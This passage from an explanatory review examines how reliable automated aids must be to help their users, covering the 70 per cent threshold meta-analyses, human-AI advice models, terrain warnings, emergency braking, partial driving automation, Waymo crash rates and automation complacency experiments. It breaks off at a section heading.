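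Finally, average performance can improve while total harm rises. Suppose an aid prevents 50 small errors a year in a factory, each costing £1,000, but causes a £1 million accident every ten years. It saves £50,000 a year in small errors and costs an average of £100,000 a year in accidents, so the factory would be better off without it. An experiment with 80 trials per person would probably detect the reduction in small errors, but would almost certainly end before the accident happened.

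## Does the 70 per cent threshold hold up?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know how accurate its Conflict Probe had to be before it would help air traffic controllers more than it distracted them. The probe, which warns that two aircraft will come too close, appeared only on a secondary screen, and the agency was considering adding it to the radar controller's main display. Rein and colleagues therefore checked the 70 per cent figure by repeating the synthesis with a different method, and put the threshold at 65 per cent. They also found little evidence for any exact figure.

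### Measuring the size of the effect

Rein and colleagues kept the four conditions for including a study but dropped several studies that had no usable comparison with unaided performance. Some of these had compared unaided people with the average result for several aids of different reliability, which doesn't show how people performed with any one aid. They added three studies, two of which had appeared since the original synthesis, for a total of 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

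For each comparison they calculated an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average performance with the aid − average performance without it) / standard deviation

The effect size d measures the gap between two sets of results, whatever the task. A positive value means that people did better with the aid. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. d is different from d', which measures sensitivity.

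Effect sizes are better than the earlier scores because they do not depend on how many people took part. One comparison for the miss-prone aid in the gauge experiment had a d of −1.01, a large harm that the earlier method would have scored as 0. It also hid differences in the size of benefits. The significant benefits in the re-analysis ranged from 0.43 to 6.46, but all would have scored 1 or 2.

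The line that best fitted the 34 comparisons was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The predicted d is −0.37 for an aid that is 60 per cent reliable, 0.34 at 70 per cent and 1.05 at 80 per cent, crossing zero at 65 per cent. Reliability accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in effect size, whereas Schuler reports that it accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the scores that Wickens and Dixon used.

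To estimate the uncertainty, Rein and colleagues drew 34 comparisons at random from their list, allowing repeats, and fitted a new line. They did this a million times. The 95 per cent interval for the crossover ran from 39 to 72 per cent, about twice as wide as the original interval of 63 to 77 per cent. Every aid in the data was at least 60 per cent reliable, and in a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, an aid that is right 39 per cent of the time is worse than a coin toss. The data therefore barely limit how low the crossover could be. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the method treated the comparisons as independent although six came from a single study.

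Nine of the 12 studies were also in the original synthesis, so the two estimates, 65 and 70 per cent, rest largely on the same evidence and do little to confirm each other.

### Where the evidence of harm comes from

Nine of the 34 comparisons had a negative effect size. All nine came from two experiments by one research group at the University of Illinois: the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, and a simulated drone mission that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006. Only four of the nine were statistically significant. As Rein and colleagues pointed out, the other ten studies could not have produced a crossover, because none found that an aid did harm.

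Two comparisons at the other extreme also had a strong influence. They came from a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes, in which a 95 per cent reliable aid had effect sizes of 5.78 and 6.46. Refitting the line to the values that Rein and colleagues list shows how much depends on these few results:

| Comparisons included | Number | Change in d for each 10 points of reliability | Crossover |
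|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Without the two largest benefits | 32 | 0.37 | 62% |
| Without the two Illinois experiments | 24 | 0.29 | About 30%, far below any aid tested |
| Without either | 22 | −0.22 | None |

In the last row, more reliable aids helped slightly less. With 22 comparisons from very different tasks, this result could easily be due to chance. Still, it means that most of these studies, taken together, neither identify a threshold nor show that reliability matters.

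The harm in the Illinois experiments was still real. The gauge experiment compared similar groups on the same task, and the loss was too large to dismiss as chance. Other studies also found harm. Five of the 16 studies in the original synthesis found significant harm, and Rein and colleagues excluded three of those five because they lacked a direct comparison. The evidence supports the claim that a poor aid can make people perform worse, but it covers too few kinds of task to establish how poor the aid must be.

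In all the Illinois experiments, people watched for failures while also doing other work, which may matter more than the aid's reliability. In the 19 comparisons where the aided task was the only one, every aid helped, with an average d of 1.8. In the 15 where people had other tasks, the average was −0.4. Leaving out the Illinois experiments raises that second average to 0.3, but only five comparisons remain.

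Aids of almost equal reliability could also have very different effects. One that was 67 per cent reliable improved performance on an artificial visual search task by about 3 standard deviations. Another with the same reliability made almost no difference to the performance of certified air traffic controllers (d = 0.07). A 64 per cent reliable aid in the drone mission had effects as low as −0.78.

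### Why percentage correct can mislead

Hitchcock and colleagues used the aid mentioned earlier, which was 95 per cent reliable but caught only 40 per cent of events, in a simulated air traffic task. The aid's other figures imply that about 4 per cent of cases were events, so an aid that never gave an alert would have been slightly more reliable.

The aid in St. John and Manes's search experiment was also 95 per cent reliable, but its sensitivity (d') was about 3.3, compared with 1.7 for the aid that caught 40 per cent of events. If events and non-events had been equally common and the alert threshold neutral, the less sensitive aid would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The regression placed both aids at the same point on the reliability scale, although the more sensitive one improved performance by about 6 standard deviations and the other by about half of one. The tasks also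 differed, so sensitivity may explain only part of the gap.

Rein and colleagues tried other measures and found none that predicted benefit better. Hit rate and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) each accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in benefit, which could easily be chance. A high hit rate is a poor guide because an aid can achieve it by sounding nearly all the time, as the false-alarm-prone gauge aid did. Positive predictive value is also a poor guide because it doesn't count missed failures. Every alert from the miss-prone gauge aid was true, but the aid missed most failures. A weaker aid in the search experiment produced large benefits even though only 23 per cent of its alerts were right.

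Aids with higher false-alarm rates tended to help less, but that relationship reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme comparisons. With so few studies, none of these results proves that a measure is irrelevant. A designer needs to know the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and how often events will occur in service.

The Conflict Probe's reliability was 96 per cent if correct rejections counted as successes and 19 per cent if they were left out. The first figure is above the whole interval for the crossover and the second is below it, so the FAA could not use the threshold to decide whether to install the probe.

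In a simulation reported in *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016), eight controllers managed busy traffic in 12 sessions using a conflict probe, which warns of predicted conflicts between aircraft. Technical faults prevented the researchers from varying the alert settings and made the alerts less reliable than planned in many sessions. Controllers ignored the probe when it was on the secondary screen but used it on the main screen, where it improved their performance. They found the large number of yellow alerts, which flagged less certain conflicts, distracting. With only eight controllers, the study was too small to establish how reliable the probe needs to be, but it suggests that putting the probe on a screen they already watched mattered more than passing a general reliability threshold.

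### Can one threshold fit every person and task?

An ideal user never does worse with an aid, so any threshold depends on how real people decide when to follow it. Suppose a person and an aid each give a yes-or-no answer, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person may change her answer. She gains if the aid was right and loses if she was. The aid improves her accuracy if:

r × (1 − p) × g > (1 − r) × p × b

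Here r is the aid's reliability and p is the user's accuracy without it. When the aid is right, g is the share of her errors that she corrects. When the aid is wrong, b is the share of her correct answers that she gives up. The table gives the value of r at which gains and losses balance.

| Her accuracy alone | She accepts good and bad corrections equally often | She accepts good corrections twice as often as bad ones |
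|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

If a person cannot tell an aid's good corrections from its bad ones, the aid has to be more accurate than she is. If she can tell them apart fairly well, a weaker aid will help. A threshold of about 70 per cent is therefore plausible for someone who is right 80 per cent of the time and has some ability to spot bad advice, but an expert would need a much better aid. Rein and colleagues had the same concern about controllers, who already perform well, and thought that even an 80 or 90 per cent reliable aid might harm their performance.

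*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a similar model, which also includes a person's general willingness to take advice. When the AI is weak, people need to be sceptical of its advice in general but recognise the rare cases where it is right and they are wrong. The paper compares this with having the person and the AI judge separately and using a tiebreaker when they disagree. The second method does better in many such cases because people do not have to judge the advice.

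Evidence from inspection work supports the idea that the benefit of automation depends on the user's skill. According to *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, marks on suspicious areas helped airport luggage screeners most when they would have done poorly alone. In a breast-screening study, similar marks helped less able readers but made the most able ones perform worse.

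The threshold rises further when people and the aid tend to make the same errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's judgement as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose the inspector from the earlier calculation, who is right 77 per cent of the time alone, weights the aid's score in proportion to its sensitivity, which would be ideal if their errors were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, she does worse with the aid than alone whenever it is less than about 70 per cent reliable. The match with Wickens and Dixon's figure is a coincidence. For an expert who is right 93 per cent of the time, the same mistake puts the threshold at about 84 per cent.

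Workload can move the threshold in either direction. A busy person has less time to tell good advice from bad, so she needs a better aid. But she may also do worse without the aid, which lowers the standard it has to beat.

The harm done by each kind of error matters too. If missing an event does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, an aid that prevents one miss for every ten false alarms it adds is worth having, even though its user is wrong more often. That aid would fail a threshold based on accuracy.

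Some tasks barely have a threshold. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard model of visual search, in which a person inspects objects one at a time and finds the target, on average, halfway through. A correct cue lets her go straight to the target. A wrong cue adds only one inspection, provided she recognises that it is wrong as soon as she looks. If she does, cueing in a room with n objects saves time on average when the cue is right more than about 2/n of the time. The room in the paper's experiment had 48 objects, which puts the threshold at about 4 per cent. This may be why two of the search experiments in the re-analysis found such large benefits.

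Real searchers do not always recognise a wrong cue. Warden and colleagues had 56 people look for objects with or without a headset that displayed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map, or a picture of the target. For one group, the cue was wrong 17 per cent of the time. The arrow and the map helped more than the picture overall, but when cues were wrong, people blindly followed the most effective type more often than the others.

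An aid can also help by signalling when it is unsure. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a formula for the accuracy of a person who follows an AI only when its confidence suggests that it is more likely to be right than she is. The table applies the formula to someone who is always 70 per cent likely to be right alone. The rows differ in how often a randomly chosen correct answer from the AI carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

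| How often a correct answer carries more confidence | AI is 60% accurate | AI is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 58% of the time | 70% | 73% |
| 76% of the time | 75% | 78% |

The 60 per cent accurate AI with informative confidence is more useful than the 70 per cent accurate AI without it (75 compared with 73 per cent). Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people who judged which colour of moving dots was most common. More informative confidence improved people's decisions, and some AIs helped more than others that were more accurate.

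Their formula assumes that people use an aid's stated confidence perfectly. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, however, people steered a simulated ship with advice from an aid that was right about 87 per cent of the time, and showing them its confidence did not improve their performance.

### Later experiments

Few experiments since the re-analysis have compared having no aid with having aids above and below 70 per cent accuracy. One is *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses. Each student did the task without an aid, with an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time, and with one that was right 50 per cent of the time and so gave no information. A different cartoon figure represented each aid, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

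In the first experiment, students used one aid for a whole session. The 50 per cent aid slowed them down but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. A second experiment mixed trials using each aid with trials using none. Both aids slowed people down, and the 82 per cent aid improved accuracy only for shapes that were hard to classify. Whether the aids helped therefore depended on whether speed or accuracy mattered more.

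The result counts against a sharp accuracy threshold at 70 per cent, but the test was lenient because students had feedback and separate figures, so they could quickly learn to ignore the useless aid. The researchers also excluded four of the 36 students in the first experiment for being wrong more than half the time when the better aid misled them on hard shapes. They took these errors as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task, but the errors could also be a sign of overreliance. In that case, the exclusion removed some of the people most likely to suffer from a bad aid.

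In the ship experiment, people followed the aid's advice less on harder problems, apparently because the aid made more mistakes on them and lost people's trust. Wickens and Dixon had warned that people may instead cling to a poor aid when a task is hard, which they compared to holding on to a "concrete life preserver". A hard task can produce either response, depending partly on whether the aid also makes more mistakes on it and whether people notice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task as well as the AI's accuracy, and recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors.

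Even a fairly good aid may make no difference to trained people. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel trained to find threats in sonar images of the seabed. Software circled possible targets. When rested, the personnel found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the software and 78.7 per cent without it, and gave about as many false alarms either way. They rejected about a fifth of the software's correct cues and accepted about a quarter of its wrong ones.

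The researchers described the software as good but imperfect, and kept its hit and false-alarm rates secret for security reasons, so nobody outside the project can say whether it was above or below 70 per cent. The researchers also ran no unaided session late in the 24-hour test, so they could not tell whether the software was the reason detection held up as people grew tired.

Schuler's meta-analysis of how often people check an aid's judgements seems at first to support the threshold independently. For alerts, his lines for checking and for following without checking crossed at a positive predictive value of about 70 per cent, and for silence they crossed at a negative predictive value of about 60 per cent. Schuler called this a "choice threshold", noted that it was close to Wickens and Dixon's figure, and suggested that people were checking appropriately.

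But his threshold describes when people check, while theirs describes when people perform worse. His scale also uses predictive value rather than overall reliability, and the two can differ widely when events are rare. The evidence on checking came from only three articles for alerts and two for silence. His lines also slope gradually, so people checked somewhat more as aids got worse, rather than suddenly starting at 70 per cent. That is sensible, but it does not show that they checked the right amount.

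### How people cite the figure, and how they could use it

Researchers often quote the threshold without its uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues call 70 to 75 per cent a "critical threshold" in their introduction, although in their own study an aid that was 50 per cent reliable did not measurably reduce accuracy. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a conference paper about air traffic controllers, states that 67 per cent reliability is associated with performance gains. It cites the conference version of the FAA work, *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2013). Yet Rein and colleagues warned in their 2012 report that 65 per cent might not be a suitable standard for controllers. Only one of their 12 studies involved air traffic control, and most tested people with no expertise in the task.

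The figure is a defensible reason for caution about an aid that scores below roughly 70 per cent on a test where events and non-events are about equally common. If its users can already do the task fairly well and have other work to do, the developer should expect that the aid may harm them and test it before installing it. An aid with a higher score needs a trial too, especially if its users are experts or the event will be rare in service. The trial should compare the intended users with and without the aid at a realistic event rate, and should also measure their other work. If a realistic rate would produce too few events to analyse, the developer can measure detection in a separate test with more frequent events and use the realistic trial to see how people respond to long runs of false alarms.

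## Do imperfect warnings and driving systems prevent more accidents than they cause?

Terrain warnings in aircraft, automatic emergency braking and one company's driverless taxis all appear to prevent many more accidents than they cause. The evidence comes from accident rates in everyday use, which include effects that a short experiment misses, such as drivers switching a system off or taking more risks because they trust it. Nobody has shown the same benefit for partial driving automation, which steers a car and controls its speed while a driver supervises.

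### Terrain warnings in aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into a mountain or the sea because they do not know it is there. The original ground proximity warning, which Wiener and Curry judged favourably, used a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground. Its successor, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's GPS position with a database of terrain and obstacles, as Flying's *How It Works* explains. This lets the system warn of high ground ahead.

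According to two studies for the FAA, the newer system could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents examined. Potter (2006) added in the FAA report *SE001* that no US-registered aeroplane carrying the system had flown into terrain. The US business aviation association NBAA (2026) credits it with a 98 per cent fall in such accidents among airlines over the past two decades. The airline association IATA recorded no such accidents in 2024, according to IT-Online, but IATA (2026) lists a turboprop crash in 2025 that killed 48 people.

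The 98 per cent figure compares accidents before and after, so it also includes the effect of everything else that changed. FlightGlobal notes that engines became more reliable, cockpit displays improved and airlines trained crews to work together better. The two FAA studies avoid this problem by looking at individual accidents, but that method requires assuming that the crew would have believed the warning and climbed in time.

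*Did Technology Improve Safety?* found that flights into terrain became less of a problem after commercial aircraft had to carry terrain warnings. Most of these accidents involved general aviation (private and business flying), where only some aircraft had to carry the warnings. This fits the view that the warnings work, although private pilots also differ from airline crews in their training and in where they fly.

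Potter's report attributes no crash to a terrain warning. A false warning can make a crew climb needlessly, but the system does not move the controls. The larger danger may be that pilots silence it. GAJSC's *Safety Enhancements*, from a US government and industry committee, calls for protections to stop pilots from permanently switching off nuisance alerts on flights near dangerous terrain. Spoofing, the broadcasting of false satellite signals, could also give the system a false GPS position, causing it to issue a false warning or miss a real mountain. IATA recorded 193 per cent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

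Some of the accidents that terrain warnings prevent begin with errors in using other automation. Aviation Today (2006) describes an Airbus that hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992 after a mix-up between the autopilot's settings for angle and rate of descent made it descend too steeply. Three years later, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon from the flight computer's database. According to the magazine, the newer warning system would have saved both aircraft. The system's benefit therefore depends partly on how many errors arise elsewhere in the cockpit.

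### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking warns a driver who is about to hit something and brakes if she does not respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 27 per cent, while warnings with automatic braking cut them by half (*Advanced driver assistance*).

The largest estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which brings together carmakers and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation matched them with police crash reports from 16 states. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) gives these reductions in crashes where the equipped car hits the one in front:

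| Severity of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The researchers did not know how far each car had driven, so they used the number of times other vehicles hit it from behind as a measure of its exposure to traffic. In simplified form, before adjusting for things like the driver's age and the weather, the calculation is:

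reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with braking) / (striking ÷ struck, without braking)

If cars without the system hit others 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it hit others 51 times for every 100, the reduction is 49 per cent.

This method assumes that automatic braking does not change a car's chance of being hit from behind, but that is the most obvious new kind of accident it could cause. CarExpert mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models, where the car brakes for no good reason, and a driver following closely might then run into it. Such crashes would raise the "struck" count and make the system look more effective.

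Suppose that cars without automatic braking hit the car ahead as often as they are hit from behind, and that the system makes a car 10 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. It would then reduce crashes into the car ahead by 44 per cent instead of 49. The added crashes would cancel out the prevented ones only if the system made a car about a third more likely to be hit. An error that large seems unlikely, because PARTS cites research using miles driven to support its assumption that the system doesn't change this risk.

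PARTS also knew only whether a car was built with the system, not whether the system was on when the car crashed. This probably matters little, since IIHS reports that the system was on in 93 per cent of more than 2,000 cars checked at dealerships in 2023. Newer versions work better. An earlier PARTS report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), found that the reduction rose from 46 per cent in 2015–17 models to 52 per cent in 2021–23 models.

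The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists is smaller and less certain. PARTS estimated 8.5 per cent fewer injury crashes involving them, but its estimate for the most serious of these crashes could be due to chance. An earlier IIHS study found 27 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians. These systems can be less reliable at detecting people in the dark, although newer ones have improved. An NHTSA rule requires nearly all new light vehicles to have automatic braking that works in both daylight and darkness. The deadline is September 2029, but the agency now wants to extend it to 2031.

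Insurance records also suggest that these systems help. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of 2015–23 Mazdas in which the benefits grew as Mazda combined more features, such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention.

### When drivers ignore warnings

A warning helps only if the driver responds to it. PARTS found no significant reduction in run-off-road crashes for cars with only a lane departure warning. For cars that could also steer themselves back into the lane, these crashes fell by about 5 per cent. Many drivers do not use the warning. In the dealership check, it was on in only 57 per cent of the cars that had it without the steering.

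Two experiments by Jiali Song and Benjamin Wolfe, in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, suggest that false alarms are a large part of the problem. In the first, 46 drivers watched dashcam videos and reported which side of the road a hazard was on. Every video contained a hazard. In trials with the warning system, beeps sounded close to the moment the hazard appeared, except in a fifth of those trials, when the system stayed silent. The beeps helped, even when they came a tenth of a second late. Beeps half a second early made drivers about 0.4 seconds faster but about 3 percentage points less accurate.

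The second experiment added false alarms. Only half of the videos contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers had a warning that was right either 80 or 50 per cent of the time. Neither warning changed how quickly or accurately they detected hazards. Drivers were right to ignore the 50 per cent warning, because a hazard was no more likely after a beep than after silence. But a beep from the 80 per cent warning meant an 80 per cent chance of a hazard, so drivers who ignored it were wasting useful information.

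The experiment may underestimate how much warnings help on the road. The drivers had nothing else to do and located about 93 per cent of hazards correctly, so warnings could do little to improve their performance. They also heard at least 20 false alarms in one session, compared with eight or fewer in several earlier simulator studies. A warning could be more useful to a driver who is looking at her phone. But hazards are far rarer in real driving, so a larger share of warnings would be false.

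A single false alarm can make drivers slower to let the next real emergency vehicle pass, though the effect may fade quickly. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 people drove a simulator that warned them when an ambulance or police car was approaching from behind. Each person received three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed that emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds on average. Those whose first alert was false delayed the next, real emergency vehicle by an average of 8.5 seconds. By the third alert, everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, and the two groups no longer differed clearly.

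Drivers can also offset some of a warning's benefit by taking more risk. Song and Wolfe cite an on-road study in which drivers with collision warnings responded faster when they got too close to the car in front, but also tended to follow more closely. The 27 per cent fall in rear-end crashes is based on a direct measure of crashes, so it already includes any such effect.

### Partial driving automation

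Partial automation systems, such as Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise, steer to keep the car in its lane and adjust its speed to keep a distance from the car in front. The best evidence so far shows no clear reduction in crashes beyond what emergency braking and similar features already achieve.

IIHS (2024) reported two kinds of study of the same Nissan and BMW models. In the first, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, did not reduce claims further, and BMW's version also had no significant effect. Claims are an imprecise measure of partial automation's effect because they include many low-speed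 bumps on roads where drivers rarely use it.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked at police reports of the crashes that partial automation might prevent. Rear-end crash rates were 49 per cent lower for Nissan Rogues with warnings and emergency braking than for Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and 62 per cent lower for those that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system. But ProPILOT Assist may not have caused the extra reduction, which was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. The extra reduction was also largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

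She could not tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed. The cars were also five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better. Even so, the possible gain is limited because drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways, which are already relatively safe. IIHS calculated that if cars drove themselves on every US interstate and never crashed there, road deaths would fall by at most 17 per cent.

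The accidents that automation causes are easier to identify than those it prevents. Investigators have linked misuse of partial automation to several fatal crashes, including the one at Mountain View, where the car steered towards a barrier and its driver did not intervene. Drivers in simulators can miss failures even when the failures are frequent. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) gave drivers an event that required intervention about every three minutes. The drivers reacted quickly to a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often failed to react when the automation stopped working at low speed.

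Emergency braking probably has a better record than partial automation because it monitors the driver instead of relying on the driver to monitor it. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) judged that sharing the driving, as partial automation requires, "seems risky", and suggested avoiding handovers if mismanaging one could kill or seriously injure someone.

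### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The best independent estimate of their safety comes from Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), two of them at IIHS. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

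The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, while more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. The researchers read the description of each incident and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported, including doubtful cases. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

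Those figures allow a simple estimate of net harm, the harm from added accidents minus the harm from prevented ones. At the human crash rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes, 139 more than occurred. The table weights crashes by severity, using illustrative weights of 1 for a crash without injury, 10 for an injury crash and 1,000 for a fatal crash.

| Worst injury | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | Weight | Weighted reduction |
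|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 43 | 75 | 1 | 75 |
| Injury, not fatal | 74 | 14 | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Unknown, probably not fatal | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Death | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Total | 203 | 64 | 139 | | 1,805 |

Net harm is therefore about −1,800 units, a large benefit. But about 60 per cent of that benefit comes from the row for deaths, which rests on very little evidence. Even if Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over this distance. Two fatal crashes would have turned the benefit into a small net harm. The evidence for the reduction in injuries is much stronger.

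The calculation also gives only the net reduction of 139 crashes, not how many crashes the taxis prevented and how many they added. The researchers judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly to another 5. If human drivers would have avoided those 10 but not the other 54, the taxis prevented 149 crashes and added 10. If human drivers would have avoided all 64, the taxis prevented 203 and added 64.

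Waymo's own figures cover more driving, about 271 million miles by its taxis up to June 2026. Waymo calculated that the taxis had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58, which is far too large a difference to be chance. The distance is still too short to tell much about deaths alone. Americans had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA figures in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), so average driving would produce only about three deaths over that distance.

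Some of the advantage may come from where and how the taxis drive. In the independent study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, although police had not recorded the limit for many of the human drivers' crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo can also withdraw its cars in bad conditions, as it did when they had trouble with floods in Atlanta. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries but could increase traffic if empty taxis add to the miles driven.

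Results also varied by city and by type of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven too little for a reliable comparison. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. Teoh and his co-authors counted all reportable crashes with cyclists and found three, compared with about 2.5 expected at human rates. That is too few to show whether the taxis are safer or more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers.

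Driverless cars have already had accidents that would be unlikely with a person at the wheel. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her. Teoh and colleagues think the dragging probably injured her further. They also mention two minor collisions that year in which Cruise cars scraped each other. Waymo's good record does not show that other companies' cars are safe. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the other companies do not have to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

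### How total deaths can fall while new people die

Suppose that 100 people would die on a city's roads each year without automation, and that automation saves 70 of them but kills 10 others who would have lived. Deaths fall to 40. The people saved could include a drunk driver who would have hit a tree, and those killed could include a careful cyclist whose bicycle the software did not recognise.

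Automation can also reduce total crashes while making most drivers less safe. Suppose that 90 per cent of drivers are careful and have 2 fatal crashes per billion miles, while the other 10 per cent have 50. If everyone drives the same distance, the average is 6.8. A system that gave everyone a rate of 4 would cut fatal crashes by about 40 per cent but double the risk for careful drivers. The International Transport Forum raised a similar possibility, that total casualties would fall but ordinary drivers would crash more in some situations, especially when they had to take over in an emergency.

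Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. That is the right comparison for estimating total deaths if automated taxis replace average driving. But a careful, sober driver deciding whether to use an automated car should compare it with her own driving, which is probably safer than average.

People may also judge the new deaths more harshly. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of US state road safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. One likely reason is that people can identify the 10 people automation killed but not the 70 it saved, which is a poor reason to value those 70 lives less.

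Other reasons are better. A pedestrian killed by an automated car never agreed to the risk. The company may have known about the fault, which can exist in every car it runs, and it can often fix the fault without giving up the benefits. Once a company knows that its software misses bicycles, the relevant comparison is with the same software without that fault, and causing fewer accidents than human drivers does not excuse leaving the fault in place.

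Harsh judgements can also lead to deaths if they stop a system that was saving more people than it killed. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber crash in 2018 and the Cruise crash in 2023 were each enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a driverless programme. Cruise had not published enough mileage data for outsiders to tell whether ending its service made the roads safer or more dangerous.

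## Are people less able to cope when a better system fails?

In experiments, people who have worked with a steady system, or one that does most of the task, tend to miss more of its failures or do worse when they have to take over. The evidence that they also lose skill over months or years is less consistent.

An operator may handle a system failure badly because she was not watching when it happened, or because she is out of practice. An alarm can bring back her attention within seconds, but restoring a lost skill can take weeks of training.

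### Watching a system that seems dependable

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

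After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, whatever the routine's reliability. Since people were clearly able to see the failures, those who missed them had probably turned their attention to their other tasks, steering and fuel management.

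The main difference in this result was between constant and varying reliability, rather than between high and low reliability. People with the highly reliable routine may have been using their attention sensibly, but those whose routine stayed at low reliability had good reason to keep checking, because it often missed malfunctions.

People also check too little when an automated aid diagnoses faults for them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises earlier experiments in which participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening two to four readings. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 per cent in another. Most of those who followed it had not opened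 all the readings they needed to check it.

In their own experiments, Manzey and his co-authors found that some participants made the error even though they had looked at the readings that contradicted the system. Some noticed the contradiction and discounted it, while others opened the right readings without taking them in. Telling people to check more often would not prevent either mistake.

### Automation that does more of the task

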